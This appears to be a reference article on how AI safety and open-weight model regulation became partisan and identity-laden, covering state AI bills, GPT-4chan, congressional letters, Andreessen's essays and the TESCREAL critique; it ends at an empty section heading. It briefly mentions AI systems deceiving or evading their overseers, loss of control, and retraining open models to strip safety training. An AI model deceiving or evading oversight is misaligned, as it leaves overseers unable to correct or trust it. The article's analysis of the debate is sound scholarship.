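# Partisan and identity-based framing of AI safety and open-weight model regulation

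## How new policy issues become partisan, and the terms of this debate

AI safety is work to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse by criminals or states or through a loss of human control over the systems. Since about 2022, much of the public argument about it, especially in the United States, has been about the people who favour it. Some politicians and investors on the right call safety work "woke" or a form of censorship, while some critics on the left call it a billionaires' ideology. Some people describe companies that let anyone download their models as reckless, and others describe them as defenders of freedom. Once people associate a regulatory question with a party, a movement or a social group, they can take a side without examining the question.

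Between 2019 and 2022, American state legislatures passed several AI laws with votes from both parties. Political scientists have since studied how that agreement came about and why it shrank. Understanding their findings requires a few definitions, because people in this debate use its terms, especially "safety", to mean different things.

### Open-weight models and safety training

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns during training. Some companies keep the weights private and sell access to the model, but anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. People often call open-weight models "open source", though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of their developers withhold the training code and data, and that some, including Meta, attach restrictive licences. Developers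 also commonly give models safety training, which makes them refuse some requests, such as for help with a weapon, or temper their answers.

Supporters value openness because it lets researchers and small firms study a model, adapt it to their own language or trade, and run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone. Openness also spreads power over the technology beyond a few rich companies and countries. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this benefit alongside the scientific and commercial ones.

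Some safety researchers worry about open-weight models because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safety training without the developer seeing it. A company can correct a closed model for all its users at once, but no one can recall an open model after its release because copies remain wherever people have stored them.

The facts that each side cites are not partisan. Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation concerned with AI safety, and at Z.AI, a company that publishes open models, call such releases "one-directional". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing open-weight misuse as a shared international interest. People who accept these facts can still disagree about a particular release, because they must also judge what specialists call its marginal risk, the harm it adds to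 what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Bengio and colleagues consider this risk difficult to estimate and warn that a series of small increases, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

### What people mean by "AI safety"

"AI safety" covers at least three kinds of work. Researchers working on control try to ensure that very capable systems do what people intend and do not deceive or evade them. Their most extreme worry is existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently ends its control over its own future. Work on misuse aims to stop people from using AI to cause harm, such as by making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. Limits on output keep chatbots and image generators from producing offensive or biased material. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others, since a chatbot that avoids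 offensive language may still help an attacker. The dispute over open weights is mostly about misuse, and Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

People disagree about which meaning of "AI safety" came first. A long-time member of the field, writing in *Alignment and safety part one*, recalls that until shortly before 2021 the term was the usual name for technical work on existential risk. People in AI ethics, who work on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation, mostly saw themselves as a separate field. But Alondra Nelson, who led the drafting of a White House "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that the founding work had always used a broad definition and that the British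 government had tried to narrow it. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from an older use of "safety" in engineering. Engineers who certify aircraft or power stations usually use the word to mean the absence of unacceptable risk to health, property and the environment. By that standard, both algorithmic bias and human extinction are later additions, so neither camp can easily accuse the other of stretching a settled term.

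Official documents on AI safety have been inconsistent about covering bias. As Fearnley and Habli recount, a discussion paper for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit grouped the dangers into societal harms (such as bias and disrupted labour markets), misuse, and loss of control. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of that summit, also covered bias, but the 2026 edition left it out to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Which harms count as safety risks affects what a law would require. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts the White House blueprint with SB 1047, a California bill about severe harms from powerful models, since a model that passed as safe under one could fail the other.

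Some people saw early that using "AI safety" so broadly carried a political risk. One attendee told Albergotti that the worry at a March 2024 meeting of a White House advisory committee was that content moderation and bioweapons would end up in the same category, and that the public would come to equate AI safety with "woke AI", the critics' label for models or rules said to impose progressive views. By then, developers had added "guardrails" to curb bias and hate speech in their products. These sometimes went too far, as when Google's Gemini drew America's founding fathers as Black. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* describes how many on the right took such errors as proof that the large AI companies could not be trusted. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), Chris Sestito, the head of an AI security company, feared that people would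 come to see all of AI safety as a censorship issue, although it also included protecting nuclear secrets.

Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, made that connection four months later, in June 2025, when he announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal office that tested advanced models, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name dropped "safety", the word that researchers on AI control use for their own field. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he said that "censorship and regulations" had been used for too long "under the guise of national security". He gave no example of anything the institute had censored, and he told the new centre to concentrate on cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers. The censorship objection fits limits on what models may say, but the institute examined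 powerful models for dangerous capabilities.

### Labels, cues and arguments

A frame presents an issue so that the audience sees a particular problem, cause and remedy. In the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition, which *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces, a frame does this by making some parts of a situation more prominent than others, and it can also promote a moral judgement. For example, if a speaker describes the release of a model's weights as arms proliferation, the problem is a dangerous capability, the cause is a careless developer, and the remedy is a licence or a ban. If the speaker describes it as publication, the problem is censorship, and the remedy is for the government not to intervene.

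Identity-based framing presents a position as belonging to a social, political or professional group, so that listeners judge it by who holds it. A party cue, a related concept, is information that a party or its leaders favour or oppose something, which voters may use as a shortcut. How far voters follow such cues varies greatly by context, according to Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party*.

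A speaker can name a group without using it as a label. Opponents of AI rules often allege regulatory capture, in which a company or industry shapes rules for its own benefit. If they say a licence would cost start-ups more than it would cost the large firms that lobbied for it, anyone can check the costs and the lobbying. The same applies to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning, and a large funder of AI safety work. Saying that its donors paid for a study and chose what it would measure is an argument about evidence, while "This is an effective altruist bill" is only a label until the speaker adds what is wrong with the bill. A rough test is to remove the group's name and see whether anything remains that could turn out to be false.

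Real statements tend to mix arguments about the term with claims about the people who use it. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, complained to Albergotti that it was absurd to use one term both for existential risk and for the number of Muslim women in headscarves in generated pictures of car mechanics. That point is about categories and passes the test. He went on to say that the confusion "benefits people obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion), which attributes the broad usage to a disliked group without evidence that the group produced it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could kill everyone, also wanted separate names for separate risks. He added, as what he called a guess, that researchers on bias were widening the term in order to stop efforts to prevent extinction.

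Robison (2021), in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, argues that a party has less influence over its own supporters when they receive information implying that it took its position because interest groups lobbied for it. If people believe a charge that interest groups have captured a party, its position may therefore sway its supporters less than it would with the party label alone.

### How AI bills in the states gained and lost bipartisan support

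Issue polarization is political scientists' term for a growing gap between the parties' supporters on a policy question. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines how it begins on a subject where the parties have not yet taken positions. The study looks at the states, which had started to legislate on AI while Congress did little. Later fights over preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, concern the same kind of state legislation.

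An online survey sent to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 drew responses from 129 offices in 44 states. About 65 percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans, and 73 percent (76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans) considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed more about the role of government. Formal regulation had the support of 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans, while most Republicans preferred that government monitor companies and offer incentives.

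The researchers paired the survey with four case studies of enacted laws: one in Idaho, one in Illinois that legislators later amended, and two in Colorado. From these they describe four possible triggers of a partisan split: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy field the bill falls into.

How legislators define a problem can affect whether a bill divides them by party. In 2019 Representative Chaney, an Idaho Republican, sponsored a bill on the algorithms that help courts decide whom to release before trial. Its supporters first warned of racial bias. Opponents replied that the bias was speculative, and a spokesman for defence attorneys called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". Chaney and his allies then shifted their argument to transparency, saying that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to any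 factor. Legislators removed the requirement that vendors show their tools were free of bias, kept public access to the tools' documents, and passed the bill unanimously. In Colorado two years later, the debate over insurers' use of AI stayed focused on racial discrimination, and the bill passed on a party-line vote.

Illinois's rules on AI in hiring show how the choice of policy tool can affect partisan support. A 2019 law, supported by both parties, required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. A 2021 amendment required companies to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires if they relied on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person. A small bloc of Republicans in each chamber voted against the amendment, even though it contained no enforcement provisions.

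Who testified also mattered. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the Colorado insurance bill or tried to gut it, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academic testified. When Colorado considered a bill the next year to restrict facial recognition by police and schools, six academics spoke or wrote in favour, only two industry witnesses opposed it, and Republicans split. In Idaho, the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, had wanted regulation from the start and was central to drafting the bill. Bail insurers lose business when courts release defendants without bail. Republicans who defer to business can therefore vote for AI rules when the technology threatens an established industry.

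The last trigger is a bill's entry into a policy subsystem. Political scientists use this term for an established field, such as criminal justice or education, with its own regular participants, problem definitions and favoured remedies. A bill tends to inherit the party lines of the field it enters. Jacobson and colleagues use "subsystem shopping" to mean searching for the field where a proposal will meet the least resistance. Idaho's sponsors presented their bill as being about government use of AI, and a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union helped by describing a lawsuit over algorithms in the state's Medicaid decisions. Colorado's sponsors put schools and police in the same bill, which kept the debate from being only about policing.

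The survey results fit this pattern. Among Democrats, 51 percent thought the risks of AI in policing outweighed its benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans, while the parties hardly differed on self-driving cars. But the policing question included the statement that civil rights groups believed such systems increased arrests in minority neighbourhoods, whereas the question on cars mentioned only malfunction and hacking. The partisan framing of the policing question may explain part of the gap between the parties.

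Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the agreement narrowed partly because some of it was never deep. Republicans could accept a notice requirement because it imposed little burden and implied approval of the technology, while Democrats could accept it as a first step, so they disagreed when stronger measures were proposed. Meanwhile, AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already had fixed positions. The developers' lobbying, scattered at first, became more coordinated, and dangers that had been vague enough to worry everyone became specific.

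This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the early agreement. The survey's response rate was about 2 percent, and the legislators who answered may well care more about AI than their colleagues do. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators. The case studies include only laws that passed, so they leave out bills that failed because of partisanship. Several triggers also changed at once. The Illinois amendment, for example, introduced both a tougher tool and a racial definition of the problem, so their effects on the votes cannot be separated. The data run from 2019 to 2022, before most of the disputes over chatbots, and none of the laws dealt with open-weight models or existential risk.

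For those later disputes, the triggers are best taken as suggestions about where to look. Labels add a named group to blame, which the state bills mostly lacked. Four questions apply to every case: who used the label, against whom, what factual claim, if any, it was based on, and what followed, whether a vote, a rewritten rule or nothing traceable to the label.

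## Open-model developers as reckless or as resisting censorship, 2022–2023

Between June 2022 and October 2023, critics, including members of Congress from both parties, described people who publish AI models for anyone to download as careless and said they put dangerous tools in the hands of abusers. The developers' defenders, most prominently the investor Marc Andreessen, blamed the calls for restraint on a small elite that wanted to decide what AI models may output. The criticism came first, starting with a project that its creator called a prank.

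### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about GPT-4chan, a language model that imitated the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan. 4chan is an anonymous forum where many users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages. Kilcher had let bots running the model post on the board without revealing that they were bots. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, according to Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient (2022). Kilcher called it "the most horrible model on the internet" and also put it on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Hugging Face limited access and then ended it, but by then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several of them offered copies elsewhere.

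Critics objected to both the bots and the download. The researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner wrote that no ethics board for research on humans would have approved the experiment. Mellor (2022) reported her complaint to business readers in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*. Kilcher replied that 4chan users expect bots and vile language. On the download, he asked for one concrete harm, or even a likely one, that older models could not have caused. In today's terms, he was arguing that the marginal risk was close to zero. Kurenkov answered that GPT-4chan came ready to produce hate speech and so saved an abuser work, and that a lack of documented victims a few days after release proved little. He accepted that the model could help researchers who study hate speech, but thought Kilcher could have sent it to those who asked.

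Kilcher took some care before releasing GPT-4chan. He consulted Hugging Face, which had not yet built a way to restrict who could download a model. His claim that GPT-4chan was more truthful than OpenAI's GPT-3 on a standard test was a weaker defence. Kurenkov pointed out that both models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version.

Within a week people were arguing about the critics as well as the model. One supporter hoped that the "safety people" would not bully independent researchers. Kilcher joked that "AI Ethics people" were just angry because he had tricked them. Kurenkov, who disapproved of the release, asked him whether he had meant to rile the "woke crowd". Oakden-Rayner received transphobic abuse, which Kilcher condemned. So people were already using "safety", "ethics" and "woke" for much the same critics, although the dispute had nothing to do with human extinction.

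On 21 June two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, circulated an open letter that 360 people had signed by 5 July. Liang and Reich (2022) called Kilcher's deployment of the model "a clear example of irresponsible practice". They granted that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic speech, for instance to detect it, and they did not ask for a law. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later warned that AI could kill everyone, and Arvind Narayanan and Alex Hanna, who became well-known critics of such warnings. Joelle Pineau, a managing director at Meta AI, also signed, eight months before Meta released the model that prompted a letter to the company from the Senate. In the summer of 2022, then, people who supported open research could condemn a reckless release without opposing openness.

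### Two letters from Congress

The charge of recklessness reached Washington in September 2022, after the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions, on 22 August. Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from California, wrote to the National Security Advisor and the White House science office, asking them to act against "unsafe" releases. She suggested export controls, which restrict the spread of technology with both military and civilian uses. Users had already made pictures of violently beaten Asian women and pornography of real people, she wrote, and some had probably made sexual images of minors. To show that the company had expected such uses, she quoted its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, who had told users that anyone wanting to make offensive things could do so on their own hardware after the release.

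Eshoo commended Stability AI's aim of widening access to the technology and said she advocated for the same cause. DataGuidance (2022) reported that in October she sent the same two offices a letter about AI and biosecurity, in which she referred back to Stable Diffusion. In both letters, she treated the lack of safeguards at release as the problem, whether the result was pornography or a biological threat. Two years later, she was among the California members whose opposition to SB 1047 appears in a letter from House Science Committee Democrats.

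Ryan Khurana, who worked for a company that sold generative AI, answered Eshoo in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). He argued that the law should punish people who misuse a general-purpose tool and leave the tool alone, as it does with Photoshop, and that the First Amendment protects much repugnant speech. He added that Stability AI also offered a filtered version, and that restrictions would keep a few rich firms as gatekeepers. These arguments about law and competition deserve an answer whatever his employer stood to gain. But the First Amendment does not protect sexual images of real children, and offenders must be found before they can be punished. Eshoo had stressed that nobody could know how many illegal images people were making on their own computers.

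By the following spring, Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, was presenting her letter as a sign that "cultural battle lines" were forming (*The coming AI 'culture war'*, 2023). He meant a split among AI researchers, not between Democrats and Republicans. Some wanted to offer models through a controlled service, while others took what he called a more libertarian approach and released the weights with few or no limits. He wanted more good-faith dialogue between the two groups.

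The parties had still not taken sides when the next letter was written. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a language model, to researchers it had approved, and within days the full model appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. On 6 June the two senior members of the Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They began by conceding that openness benefits research and competition (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023).

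They complained that Meta "should have known" the model would spread and appeared to have made no serious assessment of the consequences. They cited a test in which ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. They added that criminals would now always have access to the model.

The senators had less evidence of actual harm from LLaMA. They cited people using it to write profiles and messages on the dating app Tinder, and a Stanford chatbot built on it that its makers withdrew after it gave false and troubling answers. For malware, fraud and obscene material involving children, they cited ChatGPT, a closed model. These examples support concern about language models in general, but they do not show how much the leak added to the risk. The senators partly acknowledged this, writing that the full scope of possible abuse "remains to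 be seen". They asked Meta nine questions about its risk assessments, its vetting of researchers and its rules for future releases, but did not ask it to stop publishing models. Their charge concerned one company's conduct, and Meta could have refuted it by producing a risk assessment.

Defenders of open models nevertheless saw the letter as a threat to all such models. Three weeks earlier Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told the same subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new AI regulator, and VentureBeat reported experts' fears that the letter came at a key moment. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the letter a "nasty gram" and an example of the "politics of intimidation". His comments appear in the institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat to open source AI*, where he also says open source is an easy target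 because officials find it hard to control and companies that sell closed software would rather not compete with it.

If the senators meant to intimidate Meta, they failed. Zuckerberg reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science, and later that month VentureBeat reported that Meta planned to make LLaMA available for commercial use.

### Andreessen's argument about speech

Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), his reply to the critics of AI, on the day the senators sent their letter. He had co-founded the browser company Netscape and then Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. According to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, Andreessen said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. The essay discusses five fears about AI, and he makes the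 comparison with social media when he discusses one of them, the fear that hateful or false output will ruin society.

He concedes that any technology that produces speech will have some limits, since every country bans some content and almost every society agrees on banning child pornography and incitement to violence. But he argues that the limits always grow, because once a framework exists for removing even the worst material, government agencies and activist groups use it against whatever they dislike. He calls this slippery slope "an inevitability" and says he watched it happen up close in social media, where companies call the policing of users' posts "trust and safety".

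He claims that the same demands about hate speech, bias and misinformation are moving from social media to AI under the name of "alignment", and asks whose values AI should align with. He answers that the people making the demands belong to the "American coastal elites", whose ideology most people in the world do not share. Because he thinks AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", he expects the fight over its output to matter far more than the fight over social media. He concludes that readers should not let the "thought police" suppress AI, and warns that a "small and isolated coterie of partisan social engineers" is already trying to decide what it may do.

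The best part of this argument is the question of whose values a chatbot should follow. Someone has to decide how it answers a question about abortion or religion, and a company's staff in San Francisco have no special authority to do so. The claim that restrictions inevitably expand is much weaker. Laws against child pornography, Andreessen's own example, have lasted for decades in countries that kept a free press, and Twitter relaxed its rules after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. The humanities professor Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay line by line, objected that if the possibility of abuse were enough to condemn a rule, there could be no laws at all.

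Jacobs also thought the comparison merged two groups, those who fear AI and those who want speech codes on social media. He saw no reason to believe they were the same people, and gave Eliezer Yudkowsky as an example of someone who fears AI and "ain't exactly woke". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likewise replied that Andreessen had conflated the two. The objection is largely right, though Andreessen does separate the groups at one point. He writes that the concern about harmful speech branched off from the older concern about extinction, and that the "original AI safety people" resent the change. But he calls both groups "doomers", and he uses "alignment" for the campaign over speech, although researchers who feared losing control of AI had long used the word for their own technical problem. The same passage links to a page on aligning AI with human values from the Future of Life Institute,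 which is known for warning about existential risk. A reader who accepts his vocabulary will mistake research on keeping AI under human control for a kind of censorship.

Andreessen used "thought police" for people who want to restrict what AI may say, but Fortune (2023) broadened the label, reporting that he thought the "thought police" were trying to stop AI from reaching its full potential.

Andreessen did not name a party as his opponent, but the sources he linked to as evidence of social media censorship included Missouri's Republican attorney general and a letter from the Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee. On the same day, Missouri's Republican senator was asking Meta why it had not been more careful. Republicans could evidently resent social media moderation and, without contradiction, also want limits on the release of AI models.

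The speech argument also supports open models less than its prominence suggests. Andreessen wants "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever", but the reasons he gives are competition with large companies and access for students and anyone else who could benefit. He discusses misuse, the main complaint in both congressional letters, separately and more carefully. He agrees that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, but replies that hacking, theft and making bioweapons are already crimes, that defenders can use AI as well, and that only a totalitarian state could stop the spread of mathematics and code. The strength of these arguments doesn't depend on his opponents' politics or where they live. The arguments also don't settle whether a developer should check a model before publishing it, which was most of what Blumenthal and Hawley had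 asked about.

Much of the essay is nonetheless about motives. Andreessen borrows from economists the story of Baptists and bootleggers, who both supported Prohibition, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers because they sold illegal alcohol. He argues that in AI, the believers who fear catastrophe give cover to chief executives who want rules that keep out start-ups and open source. This claim of regulatory capture could be checked, but he then calls concern about AI risk a "cult" and says that safety researchers and ethicists "are paid to be doomers". As evidence of researchers "paid to attack AI by their universities", he linked to a Stanford report that, as Jacobs noted, found many benefits as well as causes for concern. Jacobs and the technology newsletter Disconnect both pointed out that Andreessen would profit if AI succeeded. By his own standard, readers should discount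 his essay too, which is a good reason to judge the arguments on their merits instead.

At the end he calls the engineers who build AI "heroes, every one" and complains that fearmongers paint them "as reckless villains". His praise covers everyone who builds AI, including the staff of the large closed companies. The picture of the open-model developer as resisting censorship combines this praise with his separate arguments about speech and about open source.

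### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 has a passage on enemies, which he describes as bad ideas and not bad people. In the passage, which 404 Media quotes at length, he writes that a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life has gone on for six decades under various names, among them "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". In June he had told his readers that people worried about extinction and people worried about hate speech did not get along. In the manifesto he instead presents their concerns as different names for a single campaign, together with environmental policy and corporate social responsibility, which American conservatives already disliked. He offers no evidence that the campaign exists, and it is hard to see what evidence could disprove it, since its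 supposed members need not agree on anything or know one another.

The manifesto does argue from consequences. It says that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI would have prevented, which Andreessen calls "a form of murder". Any regulator should take the harm from delay seriously, but must also weigh it against the harm a bad release could do, some of which Andreessen himself had acknowledged in June.

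Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) described most of the manifesto as a familiar statement of faith in technology, but said Andreessen went too far near the end. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disputed Andreessen's claim to stand outside politics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, called himself a techno-optimist too in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, but argued that reaching good outcomes means working on the risks and "not casting those who recognize those risks as the enemy". In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), a conversation published in June 2026, Andreessen still counted regulation among the biggest barriers to progress in AI.

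### A model for every group

Some developers of "uncensored" models, which lack the usual refusals, took a more pluralist view of whose values a model should reflect. They argued that any set of limits expresses somebody's values and no set suits everyone, so every political or religious group should be able to have its own model, which open weights would make possible. This argument requires only that people disagree about values, not that anyone is conspiring to censor them. Studies of the political slant of chatbots give its supporters some reason to think that the default is not neutral.

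Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, whose company keeps its models closed, had predicted something similar in November 2022. In a passage the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Clark expected "endless political battles" over which biases a model should display, and eventually as many approaches as ideologies. He did not recommend this, and thought it would be "extraordinarily messy". He also expected companies to adapt a single model to different markets. If they do, people could have models that suit their values without open weights, though the companies would still decide which values to offer.

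A commercial version appears in an article, reposted by Low (2024), about Kindroid, an AI companion app that runs on open models. Its developer, Meng, wanted an AI that could "resonate" with both a "New York artist" and someone from the deep South. He preferred to start from a model without guardrails so that users could define their companion's personality, and the app's offerings included sexual conversation. He wanted a single model with as few built-in values as possible that customers could shape themselves, rather than a separate model for each community.

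Pluralism is a good answer to disputes about tone, politics, religion and sex between consenting adults, where the person who chooses the model bears most of the consequences. It does not address harm to other people. The women whose faces appeared in pornography made with Stable Diffusion had not chosen a permissive image generator, and a group's right to a chatbot that shares its faith does not entitle it to one that helps with fraud. GPT-4chan was itself built to imitate one community. Kristin Tynski, who was glad that Kilcher had started the conversation, asked him what would happen if most content came from models "ideologically replicating one specific worldview".

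The statements of a few public figures do not show how many open-model developers hold any of these views, because many people who publish models seldom write about politics. Kilcher wanted to provoke, Mostaque and Meng had products to promote, and Andreessen was an investor speaking on behalf of engineers. Pineau, whose company published LLaMA, had signed the letter against GPT-4chan. Their statements do show that people who favoured open models disagreed about what responsible release required.

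## Criticism of AI safety from the left

Many of Andreessen's critics on the left were just as hostile to the people he called doomers. They argued that talk of extinction suited the companies building AI, that billionaires funded it, and that it drew attention away from the workers, artists and minorities whom AI was already harming. "The left" is a loose name for these critics, most of whom were researchers and few of whom spoke for the Democratic Party. They shared a belief that the main danger of AI lies in corporate power and inequality.

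Left-wing critics of AI safety mix claims about ideas, money and who belongs to a movement, and each kind of claim needs its own evidence. Public records can show a donation without showing how much influence the donor had, and neither the donation nor the influence is evidence about whether AI might escape human control.

### The reply to the pause letter

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In the letter's best-known passage, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the institute asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and insisted that "unelected tech leaders" must not decide. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms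 of large language models. Three days after the letter appeared, the paper's listed authors published a reply criticizing it.

In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded to the open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without permission, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" because it makes a machine seem responsible for what its builders do. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and model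 designs and answer for their products' output. They argued that gig workers, artists and immigrants facing "digital border walls" should have a say in those decisions, as well as academics and executives.

The letter's text mostly supports the complaint about omissions. The letter did ask whether people should "automate away all the jobs", but as a question about the future. The reply's dismissal of "human-competitive intelligence" as imaginary is now hard to defend, since AI models match skilled people at a good deal of intellectual work. That progress alone does not show that people will lose control of them.

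The claim about money is partly documented. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation gave the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, the largest gift from any listed donor. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the reply, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI [the institute]". Musk, who had left OpenAI on bad terms, might well have gained from a delay to its next model. The reply also charged that academics enjoying the AI boom are "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley", but it gave no figures.

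Gebru and colleagues also called the institute "longtermist". Longtermism is the view that people in the far future count morally as much as people alive now, and its followers often conclude that preventing extinction should come before almost anything else. The reply linked the institute to a vision of "radically enhanced posthumans" colonising space. Gebru and colleagues did not say the same of everyone who signed the letter, but they were "dismayed" that so many computing professionals had signed. In a footnote they complained that the letter listed eugenics, which has a long record of harm, as only potentially catastrophic. Eugenics was central to a much broader accusation a year later.

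### TESCREAL

In April 2024 Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who had spent years among longtermists, published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the journal *First Monday*. The acronym, which they had used since 2023, stands for seven overlapping ideologies. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance human beings, and extropians formed the first organised transhumanist movement. Singularitarians expect an AI to improve itself until it far surpasses humanity. Cosmists hope to spread through space and re-engineer it, and rationalists try to improve their own reasoning. The other two ideologies are effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that figures such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had ties to so many of these movements that listing them all each time became unmanageable.

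Gebru and Torres ask why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly any intellectual task. Jaiswal (2025) summarises their answer in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Early eugenicists tried to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children, and some of them developed transhumanism. From the 1990s, a second wave hoped to use genetic engineering and other technologies to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres see the effort to build AGI as a continuation of this project, aimed at creating a superior being. They argue that the old prejudices survive among its supporters, citing a preoccupation with IQ and approving references to Charles Murray, whose writing on race and intelligence they consider racist. In their view, promises of utopia and warnings of apocalypse are "two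 sides of the same coin", because both make AGI seem important enough to excuse harm done along the way. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, accuses the movement of using the language of "safety" to "evade accountability" on its own page, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

The paper's best argument is about engineering and does not depend on this history. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, Gebru and Torres point out that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, whereas a system with no defined purpose "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Testers can check whether a general model helps with biological weapons, but a reassuring result is little evidence about uses they did not think of. Engineers who certify aircraft would recognise this problem, as would researchers who fear losing control of AI. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star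 goal of AI research* (2025) makes a related criticism on scientific grounds, arguing that talk of AGI has mired the field in controversy instead of uniting researchers around shared goals.

Historians can verify parts of the genealogy. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" (in 1957, according to Globaia's guide to the paper), led the British Eugenics Society. It is much harder to show that these ideologies drive today's race to build AGI, because companies would have commercial reasons to build general-purpose systems even without them.

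The claim about who belongs is the weakest. Jaiswal's list of billionaires who subscribe to the ideologies or share their vision of the future includes Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dustin Moskovitz and Marc Andreessen, who had put "existential risk" on his own list of enemies. Torres explains this grouping by saying that doomers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, imagine the same future of immortality and space colonies and disagree only about how likely AI is to kill everyone first. That may be true of some of them. But the disagreement matters far more to a legislator than the shared vision, because one side wants to halt the technology and the other wants no rules. Andreessen, writing from the opposite side, had also grouped distinct camps together in his manifesto.

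Gebru sometimes applied the label very broadly. In May 2023, People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023) quoted her as writing that Yoshua Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle by discussing rogue AI and citing Bostrom. A year earlier, Bengio and Alex Hanna, a researcher at Gebru's institute, had both signed the letter against GPT-4chan. If discussing rogue AI and citing its best-known theorist were enough for membership, almost everyone who studies the danger would belong. The paper itself is more careful and acknowledges that many people working on AGI do not hold these views.

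### Origins, probabilities and the variety of people worried

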